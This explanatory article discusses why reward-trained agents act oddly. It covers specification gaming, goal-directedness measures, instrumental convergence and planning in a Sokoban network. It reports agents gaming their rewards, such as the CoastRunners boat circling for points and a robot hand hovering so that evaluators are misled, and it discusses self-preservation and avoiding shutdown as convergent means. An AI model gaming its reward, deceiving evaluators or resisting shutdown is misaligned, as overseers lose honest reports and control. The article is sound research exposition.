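# Arbitrary-seeming actions of AI agents trained by reward

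## How reward shapes an agent, and when its actions look arbitrary

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated warehouse or a conversation with a person. Its actions earn a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The method is appealing because nobody has to write out the right behaviour beforehand, but this is also why agents can surprise the people who built them.

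Agents trained this way sometimes do things that no stated objective calls for. They pace in circles, repeat odd words, always take the same one of several equally good options, or pursue something other than the reward. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, have several explanations for such behaviour. It matters which one is right, because a leftover habit that leads nowhere is only a minor flaw, but the same action could be a warning sign if it serves a purpose that nobody has noticed.

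### The boat in CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, an agent that the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

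The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movements to reach them just as they reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way down the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and higher than it could have got by completing the course normally.

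The circling looks senseless to a viewer who expects a race, but it is good play given how the game awards points. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats it as the optimal policy under the agent's reward. The title refers to behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020. In one, a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera. This is absurd as an attempt at grasping, but it makes sense because the reward depended on human evaluators, and from the camera's position a hovering hand could look like a grasping one.

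Whether an action seems "inexplicable" depends on what the observer knows, and knowing the reward is only part of that. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the experts watching knew that the program had to win. The move still surprised them because they could not explain how it would help, and it proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move and the cheating solutions on one spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. The difference is whether the specification was right, which an observer cannot tell from the action alone.

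### The training loop

The explanations in dispute depend on how reward changes an agent, so the mechanics are worth setting out. At each step the agent receives information about its situation, or state, and picks an action. Its rule for picking is the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A complete run from a starting state to an end, such as one play of a game, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

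$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. Two wasted steps cost such an agent about two percent of its return. A pointless detour can therefore be cheap without being free.

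Many training methods descend from one simple rule, the basic policy-gradient update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the program, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that state. Training consists of letting the agent act for some episodes, computing the returns, updating the parameters, and repeating with the new policy.

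Suppose a policy has two actions, left and right, with one parameter for each. The usual softmax formula turns these parameters into probabilities, which both start at 50 percent. If the agent happens to go left and receives a return of 1, one update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of going left to 52.5 percent. A return of 10 would raise it to 73 percent. The size of the return determined how far the policy shifted towards going left again, although the agent received no instruction that left was correct.

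The simplest version of the rule weights every action in an episode by the episode's total reward. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation in its teaching material, points out that this makes little sense, because rewards received before an action have no bearing on how good it was. The version above counts only later rewards. Practitioners also subtract a baseline, commonly the average return from the state where the action was taken. An action followed by an average result then leaves the policy unchanged, and one followed by a worse result becomes less likely.

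Two features of the rule are relevant to odd behaviour. First, the return only scales the step, so the rule doesn't require the agent to perceive, represent or want the reward. Second, the rule cannot distinguish the actions that earned a reward from those that merely came before it. In a single episode both get credit, and only averaging over many episodes separates them. If OpenAI had trained its boat with this rule, a successful lap of the lagoon would have strengthened the steering that led to the targets and, temporarily, any needless swerve just before them.

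### The same loop for language models

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this in RL terms, with the model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, a stage called pretraining, and then apply RL.

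The reward comes from a grader, a program or model that scores the finished answer. Sometimes the grader is itself trained: people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to their choices. In the standard form that *Reinforcement Learning* gives, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A wider gap in scores means a more confident prediction. Another language model can replace the human raters. For mathematics and programming, it takes less work to have a program check whether the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. The reward is then 1 or 0.

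The policy-gradient idea carries over with small changes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) names two representative methods, REINFORCE, which is the rule given above, and GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, often about eight. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's weight, so a stray "hmm" in a proof is weighted the same as the decisive step.

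Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the pre-RL model, because a policy that drifts freely can overfit to the reward. As a result, a trained language model retains much that it did not learn from the reward.

### Where a disposition comes from, and what the agent is after

An observer who sees an agent act oddly can ask what in training produced the disposition to act that way, or what, if anything, the agent is trying to achieve when it acts. These are different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

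To answer the question about training, we need to know which behaviour the agent happened to try, what the reward strengthened, and what was there before RL began. R1-Zero shows how easy it is to get this history wrong. During training, the model began to write increasingly long chains of reasoning and to go back over its own work, which drew a lot of press attention as an ability that RL had created from nothing. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that many researchers dispute this. The general view by then was that the pretraining data already contained this kind of reasoning and that RL amplified it. When researchers applied RL to a model without such patterns in its pretraining, the behaviour did not appear. A strange verbal tic in a language model might likewise have been there before RL began.

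The question about aims is what the agent is trying to do now, if it is trying to do anything. In the boat's case, circling in the lagoon brought high scores, and training made circling more likely. That history fits at least three accounts of the trained agent. It might be steering to hit targets, or to raise the score, or it might have no real aim, only a large set of trained responses to what appears on the screen. All three predict the same circling in the original game, because hitting a target and gaining points always happen together. To tell them apart, one would have to alter the game, for instance by moving the targets or making them worth no points. So the fact that reward produced the circling does not show that the agent wants reward, and some alignment researchers argue that trained agents generally do not optimise for reward.

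### Reward, intention and goal

In the boat example, the reward was the game's score, but the designers intended the agent to finish the race. The agent may also have had a goal of its own, which nobody wrote down and an observer can only infer.

The field's ordinary language blurs the problem that training has to solve with what the trained program pursues. *Reinforcement Learning* begins its formal treatment by stating that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. This is a reasonable statement of the training problem, but it is not a finding about what the finished program pursues. The usage reflects what RL researchers call the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan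 (2024) credit the hypothesis with much of the field's success but warn against taking it for granted.

Abel and colleagues base part of their case on the gap between intention and reward. According to a recent analysis they draw on, a reward function of the usual kind can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that any two outcomes be comparable. People's purposes don't always meet this requirement. For example, Abel and colleagues suggest that a walk on the beach and eating breakfast may have no common measure. But rewards are numbers, and any two numbers can be compared, so a designer with no view on how two outcomes rank will still end up with a reward function that ranks one above the other or declares a tie. Some attitudes to risk can't be expressed as a single number either. The boat's designers made a simpler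 mistake, since they could have rewarded finishing the race. But even a careful designer's reward function may settle questions that the designer's intention left open.

The gap between reward and the agent's own goal is harder to describe. The paper's more basic complaint is that RL has standard mathematical models of an environment but no agreed model of an agent. As a result, no agreed part of the formalism specifies what a trained agent is pursuing. Anyone who wants to know has to infer it from the agent's behaviour or internal workings, and needs a standard for when it is justified to say the agent has a goal at all.

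### Six candidate explanations

The scoring rule largely explains the boat's behavior. An action is harder to explain when the observer knows the reward and the action still seems to earn nothing. For example, a warehouse robot might turn a full circle before every pick-up, even though its reward in training depended only on parcels delivered. The table gives six possible explanations for the circle. More than one can be true, partly because some concern the action's history and others its aim. A habit may begin by accident and later become something the robot prefers for its own sake.

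| Explanation | What it would mean for the robot's circle |
|---|---|
| Hidden purpose | The circle helps to bring about something else that the robot pursues, and the observer has missed the connection. |
| Choice left open | Circling and not circling earn the same reward, so something other than the reward decides between them. |
| Accidental habit | Circling happened to come before reward in training, and the updates strengthened it although it contributed nothing. |
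| Learned preference | Training left the robot with a preference for circling, or for something that comes with it, for its own sake. |
| Reward-seeking | The robot circles because it believes that its grader rewards circling. |
| Inconsistency | No stable aim lies behind the circle, and in the same situation another time the robot might do something else. |

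## What makes behaviour goal-directed

Some explanations of why the warehouse robot moves in a circle assume that it has a goal, but the movement could also be an accidental habit that serves no goal. To choose between these explanations, an observer needs a standard for when a system has a goal.

Most attempts to set a standard for goal-directed behaviour start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. He held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the currents in the chip. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and ask what a good player would do. Treating an alarm clock this way adds nothing, because anyone who knows the set time already knows when it will ring. On this view, having goals is a matter of degree, because an assumed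 goal can predict behaviour well or badly.

### The twitching robot

Decision theorists usually describe goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. According to coherence arguments, such as the money-pump argument, an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes act against its own interests. These arguments may seem to imply that a very capable agent will maximise some utility function and will therefore pursue goals.

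In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. A robot that does nothing but twitch perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to every other sequence. A robot that lay still would maximise a different function just as well. Others had noticed before Shah that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* acknowledges, because someone can always rank the history that actually happened above all the others. One reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, extends the point to every object in the universe, since each perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to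 the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

A utility function of this kind fits a robot's random twitching only because someone wrote it after watching the robot. It can't be used to predict the behaviour, because nobody can say which twitch it will reward next without already knowing the next twitch. If the robot broke down, there would be a utility function that ranks the breakdown highest too. A robot that had the goal of twitching as much as possible would protect its power supply and keep away from people who might switch it off, but a robot whose motors run on random numbers does neither.

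The reply to Shah also suggests that an agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you, if it is a good idea for you to model the agent as a utility maximiser. This is close to Dennett's criterion. You learn nothing about an agent from the mere existence of a utility function that fits its behaviour, and a definition that uses this criterion has to exclude functions that merely copy the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

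### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function. The paper's running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then moves left or right.

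The calculation begins with a causal model, which here has three variables: the position of the cheese ($S$), the mouse's move ($D$) and whether the mouse gets the cheese ($T$). The investigator then proposes that $D$ is a decision and $T$ its target, and assigns $T$ a utility, say +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

Next comes a prediction of how a creature with that utility function would behave. It would be a mistake to expect perfect play, because a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. So for every average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is the standard measure of randomness, hence the name. This keeps the prediction from assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, the resulting policies all have the form

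$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is the average utility of move $d$ in situation $s$. The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At zero the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy settles on the best move. When $\beta$ is negative, the policy favours the worst move.

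The last step is to find the $\beta$ that best predicts the real behaviour and to compare its predictions with random guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual policy and $n$ is the number of available moves. For several decisions in a row, the score is the sum of the terms for each decision, and the policies take later utility into account. The score is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

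Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The formula gives the probability of moving towards the cheese as $e^\beta / (e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$. The best prediction sets this to 0.8, which requires $\beta = \ln 2$, since $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.18 - 0.32 = -0.50$$

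Random guessing gives each move a probability of one half, and $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's score is therefore $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$ nats. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, so its log-probability is 0 and the score is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, because no value of $\beta$ predicts its moves better than guessing.

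MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten trials with the perfect mouse favour the goal-directed policy by 1,024 to 1, while ten with the 80 percent mouse typically favour it by only about 7 to 1. The score doesn't depend on the units of utility, because if every utility doubles, the best $\beta$ halves and the predictions stay the same.

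A mouse that consistently runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. This makes some sense, since a mouse that misses the cheese every time must be responding to where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could call such a mouse negatively goal-directed by multiplying the score by −1 whenever the policy does worse than random, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. An investigator trying to explain an action may also prefer the unsigned version, since it can show that the cheese matters to the mouse before anyone knows whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

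### Keeping the agent's own actions out

A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, gets the maximum score of 0.69, because a utility function that assigns 1 to going left predicts its behaviour perfectly. The twitching robot is the same kind of case. MacDermott and colleagues accept that, given a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions.

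MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the utility function depend only on chosen variables other than the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. This in effect leaves only three utility functions: one ranks getting the cheese higher, one ranks not getting it higher, and one ranks the two equally. The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half of the time, so none of the three predicts its moves better than guessing, and it scores 0. They also prove that no system can be goal-directed towards something it cannot influence, so the twitching robot scores 0 with respect to anything its twitches do not affect. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, which would also lower the twitching robot's score because its function has to list every twitch.

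Even after excluding actions, the investigator must choose which variables to measure against. The mouse's final position is not an action, but the left-going mouse again scores 0.69 when measured against it. That score may be right if the mouse likes the left side, but misleading if the mouse has a stiff leg and can only turn one way. The problem is acute for a language model, because its text is its action, and measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would reveal little. The score can also come out too low, if the system pursues something that nobody included as a variable. A low score therefore means that the chosen variables gave little evidence of a goal, and the system may still have one.

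Sometimes the goal that predicts behaviour best is narrower than the reward. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the optimal policy each time. The goal-directedness score measured against the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. They then had an algorithm search for the utility function over positions that best predicted the policy. This score stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did.

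MEG has two further limits that matter for odd behaviour. It does not distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse wants cheese only to be full, and its moves affect its fullness only through the cheese, it must score at least as high for cheese as for fullness. The score also covers only the conditions under which someone observed the system. If hitting targets and gaining points always occurred together under those conditions, OpenAI's boat would get the same score for both. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might distinguish true goals from ones that merely correlate with them, but they leave this to future work.

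### Performance relative to ability

The 80 percent mouse raises another difficulty. It may have little interest in cheese, or it may be doing its best with a poor sense of direction. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG ignore the difference, although how well an agent performs arguably says more about what it can do than about what it is trying to do. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

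$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance within its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

where each performance is an average return. A score of 1 means that the agent made full use of its abilities, 0 means that it did no better than chance, and a negative score means that it did worse. Suppose that random stacking gives a tower 15 cm high, that a model could build one of 17 cm if it used all its skill, and that it actually builds one of 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75.

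The best performance within an agent's abilities is difficult to estimate because nobody observes it directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into parts and testing the model on each part separately. They then simulate how well the model would do on the whole task if it handled every part as well as it did in those tests.

The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. In the cognitive effort task, the model is given the heights and must work out how to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the plan-and-execute task, it must also build the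 towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupt the work. A combined task requires measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, even on these modest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They also appeared to fall somewhat short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was too small to be certain.

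The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation than when they faced the whole task at once, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause.

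The measure also differed from plain success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on the measure because they built towers about as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers nearly perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the information-gathering task, but it still performed far below its abilities.

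These results cover one simple environment and models that are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. A more basic limitation is that the score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model that takes too few measurements may be pursuing another aim it acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short. Persistence does not always show an aim either. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and measured the same block repeatedly, so a simple count of measurements would overstate how goal-directed they were. Psychologists distinguish habit from purpose in animals by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the action continues.

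The following table shows the mouse's scores on the two measures. Getting the cheese is the target in the MEG column and the mouse's assumed task in the other.

| Mouse | MEG (nats) | Score relative to ability |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time, could do so always | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time, can do no better | 0.19 | 1 |
| Moves at random, could always reach it | 0 | 0 |
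| Always goes left, could always reach it | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese, could always reach it | 0.69 | −1 |

The scores differ most for the mouse that avoids cheese, because MEG measures whether the cheese helps to explain the mouse's behaviour, while the other score measures whether the mouse is doing what someone told it to do. MEG is the relevant measure for an action that no stated objective calls for, since there is no assigned goal to compare the action with.

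Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, offer a third approach, which needs no candidate goal. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. One picks an action for every state at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is optimal for it. The score of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio of its probabilities under the two procedures:

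$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million policies, so the denominator is about one in a million. A policy scores high if it is optimal for an unusually large share of reward functions. A second version uses only sparse reward functions, which attach reward to a few states or transitions. This is another way to rule out convoluted rewards tailored to one policy, such as the twitching robot's utility function.

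Counting all the reward functions is infeasible, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which procedure produced a given policy, and compute the ratio from its output. In small random environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy took actions that left it in the same state. Policies looked less goal-directed if they did this, and more goal-directed if they kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera also tried an analogue on the language model LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuning copies on mathematics problems, some with a training signal from every token and others with a signal from only one or ten tokens. A classifier could tell the copies apart by their internal activity, even on a second set of problems. This falls well short of detecting a goal, because a sparse training signal need not produce an agent that pursues one.

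### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any measure of goal-directedness could be objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that a score describes how well an observer's chosen model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are extreme cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the mouse's choices again make no difference. A defender of MEG can answer that it gives a score of 0 in such cases, which is the right result for a measure of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this answer for the missing cheese and reply that 0 is then also the highest score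 any behaviour can get, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But this is a problem only if the score is a share of the possible maximum. If it measures evidence, a score of 0 means that this grid cannot show what the mouse wants, and the investigator should try another grid. The ratio from Everitt and colleagues handles these cases less well, because the best possible performance equals random performance and the formula divides by zero.

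Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or anything yellow. It might want to eat now, or to stop other mice from eating. Each description predicts the same run in the original grid, and the list could go on indefinitely. Experiments can rule out some descriptions, for instance by putting a yellow block on one side and white cheese on the other. But they leave every untested distinction open, and the mouse may never have been in a situation that would settle some of them.

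Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard take to show that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that goals leave no common trace in the weights. But the experiment was small and used raw weights, whereas other researchers look for goals in a network's activity while it runs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes combining behavioural tests with an examination of the agent's internal representations. The tests place the agent in deliberately altered environments and give it tasks with several goals.

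The best defence is to concede that these measures depend on the investigator's choices, but to argue that this does not make them arbitrary. MacDermott and colleagues say themselves that their score depends on the chosen variables, and Dennett tied goals to the usefulness of predictions from the start. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame will agree on how fast a train is going. Similarly, two investigators who agree on the variables, the environment and the class of utility functions will compute the same score for the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to treating the measures as practical tools, provided that users state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. For the warehouse robot, investigators can therefore defend the claim that parcels predict its movements better than battery level does. They have much less support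 for claiming to have found the one thing it really wants.

### Acting for no further end

The robot may still have an aim in making its circle even if the circle serves nothing else. Philosophers of action discuss a similar case in people. On the standard account, people act intentionally because of a desire and a belief that together make sense of the action. Someone goes to the kitchen, for example, because she wants a drink and believes there is one in the fridge. In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse identified a class of actions that don't fit this account and called them arational. People kick doors that won't shut, gouge the eyes out of a portrait of someone they hate, ruffle a child's hair in a burst of affection, or roll around in a dead spouse's clothes.

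Hursthouse holds that someone who kicks a door in the grip of an emotion does so intentionally, unlike someone who sweats from fear, but not for a reason. On her view, nothing truthfully completes the sentence "she kicked the door in order to ...". *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) summarises her as holding that being in the grip of the emotion explains such an action better than any belief and desire.

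Her critics answer that these actions do involve a belief and a desire, for instance a desire to express anger and a belief that kicking the door will do it. Scarantino and Nielsen reject this answer because they hold that beliefs and desires are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. *Emotional Actions Without Goals* goes further and argues that some emotional actions have no goal at all, whether or not people do them for a reason.

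The examples show that an action can be non-instrumental, meaning that it serves no further end, and still be goal-directed. The widow who rolls around in her husband's clothes may first have to look for them, and if one wardrobe is empty she will try another. She is trying to reach the clothes, although being among them leads to nothing else she wants. An angry man who lashes out at whatever is nearest also serves no further end, but he may not be aiming at anything in this sense, and his action is harder to predict from a goal than the widow's.

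The same distinction can apply to a trained agent without emotions. If the warehouse robot has a terminal preference for circling, it wants to circle as an end in itself. It might instead have an impulse, a disposition to turn whenever it sees a parcel, regardless of what the turn brings about. In an open aisle, the two kinds of robot would behave alike. MEG would not distinguish them there either, because a completed circle is so close to being the robot's own action that almost any circling robot would score high. To tell them apart, an investigator could put a crate where the robot usually turns. A robot that prefers to circle should move the crate or go somewhere with more room, while one with only an impulse would start its turn and bump into the crate, or skip the circle and pick up the parcel.

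## Odd actions that serve a hidden purpose

An instrumental action is one that an agent takes because it helps achieve something else the agent pursues. People who cross a kitchen to fetch a glass usually don't care about the walk itself. The warehouse robot's circle would be instrumental if turning let its camera see a blind spot behind it, which helped it avoid collisions on the way out. An observer who knew about the parcels but not the blind spot would think the turn was pointless.

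Such hidden purposes are plausible because the same means can serve many different ends. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) built the argument known as instrumental convergence on this idea. In Bostrom's version, quoted in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), achieving certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The usual example is self-preservation. A robot that delivers parcels and a robot that paints them have different goals, but neither can achieve its goal after someone has switched it off. Information and time to think are almost as widely useful.

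The thesis gives an observer a reason to look for a purpose behind an odd action, even one with no visible link to the agent's goal. It also means that finding the purpose may reveal little about the goal, since a robot that guards its battery could have almost any goal. The thesis does not establish that a given agent will pursue the means in question. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that something that helps with one may conflict with the rest. A useful means can also have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. An observer can easily invent a purpose for almost any action, so a proposed purpose needs to be tested.

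### Pacing in Sokoban

The clearest tested case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained a small recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The network received a reward of +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step.

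The trained network sometimes moves around the board before it touches a box. On one level it went up and down several times before solving the puzzle, even though each step reduced its reward. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspected that the extra steps gave the network more time to plan, since it runs another round of computation with each step.

The researchers recorded a cycle whenever the game returned to an earlier state, with the player and every box back where they had been. After removing duplicates that passed through the same states, they had 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level, when a plan would be most useful.

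They then gave the network time to think by showing it the opening picture of a level several times. Its memory updated each time, but it could not move and was not penalized for the delay. With six of these thinking steps, it solved 81.3 percent of the medium levels, up from 76.6 percent. Of all the medium levels, 6.9 percent went from failed to solved, and 2.2 percent went from solved to failed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit in another agent of the same design.

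Free thinking time also removed about three quarters of the cycles in the first five steps. On the level where the network had wandered up and down, it now went straight to the first box and then played the same solution as before.

In another experiment, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced each cycle, wherever it occurred, with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60 percent of cases, the network then behaved exactly as it had after the real cycle for at least 30 steps. This is good evidence that in those cases the walking only gave the network more time. In 82 percent of cases, no new cycle began within as many steps as the original cycle had lasted. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, present this figure as confirmation that the network uses cycles to form a plan. The 82 percent figure is harder to interpret than the first, because it needs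 a comparison with how often a new cycle follows an ordinary one.

The network's internal activity is consistent with this explanation. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from this activity which way each box will move, and found that the network's plan improved over the free thinking steps. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the earlier work also found that the plan changed faster while the network paused, as it often does for a few steps before acting.

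Several findings support the thinking-time explanation, and each could have gone against it. The cycles were spread unevenly over each level, and the plan changed faster during these delays than at other times, which gave some reason to connect walking with planning. When the network received free time, most of its early cycles disappeared, and the extra time helped it solve levels. The explanation would have been in serious trouble if either of these last two results had been absent. About a quarter of the early cycles survived the free time, so some of the pacing may well be accidental. A smaller recurrent network lost only about 60 percent of its cycles, which Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take to mean that more of them were accidents.

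### Whether the network paces in order to think

The same results also fit an explanation in which the behavior is less purposeful. A network that acts on its best current plan while still revising it will sometimes set off, change course and come back. Giving the network thinking time before it moves would also stop this, because the plan would have settled by then.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues saw something similar on a level they built with two equally good routes. The network went right for three steps, returned to the start and went left. When they altered its internal activity to favour one route, it followed that route consistently. They also trained a probe to detect whether the network was in a cycle, but the probe did only modestly better than a rule that always answered yes. This suggests that the network has no clear internal record that it is pacing.

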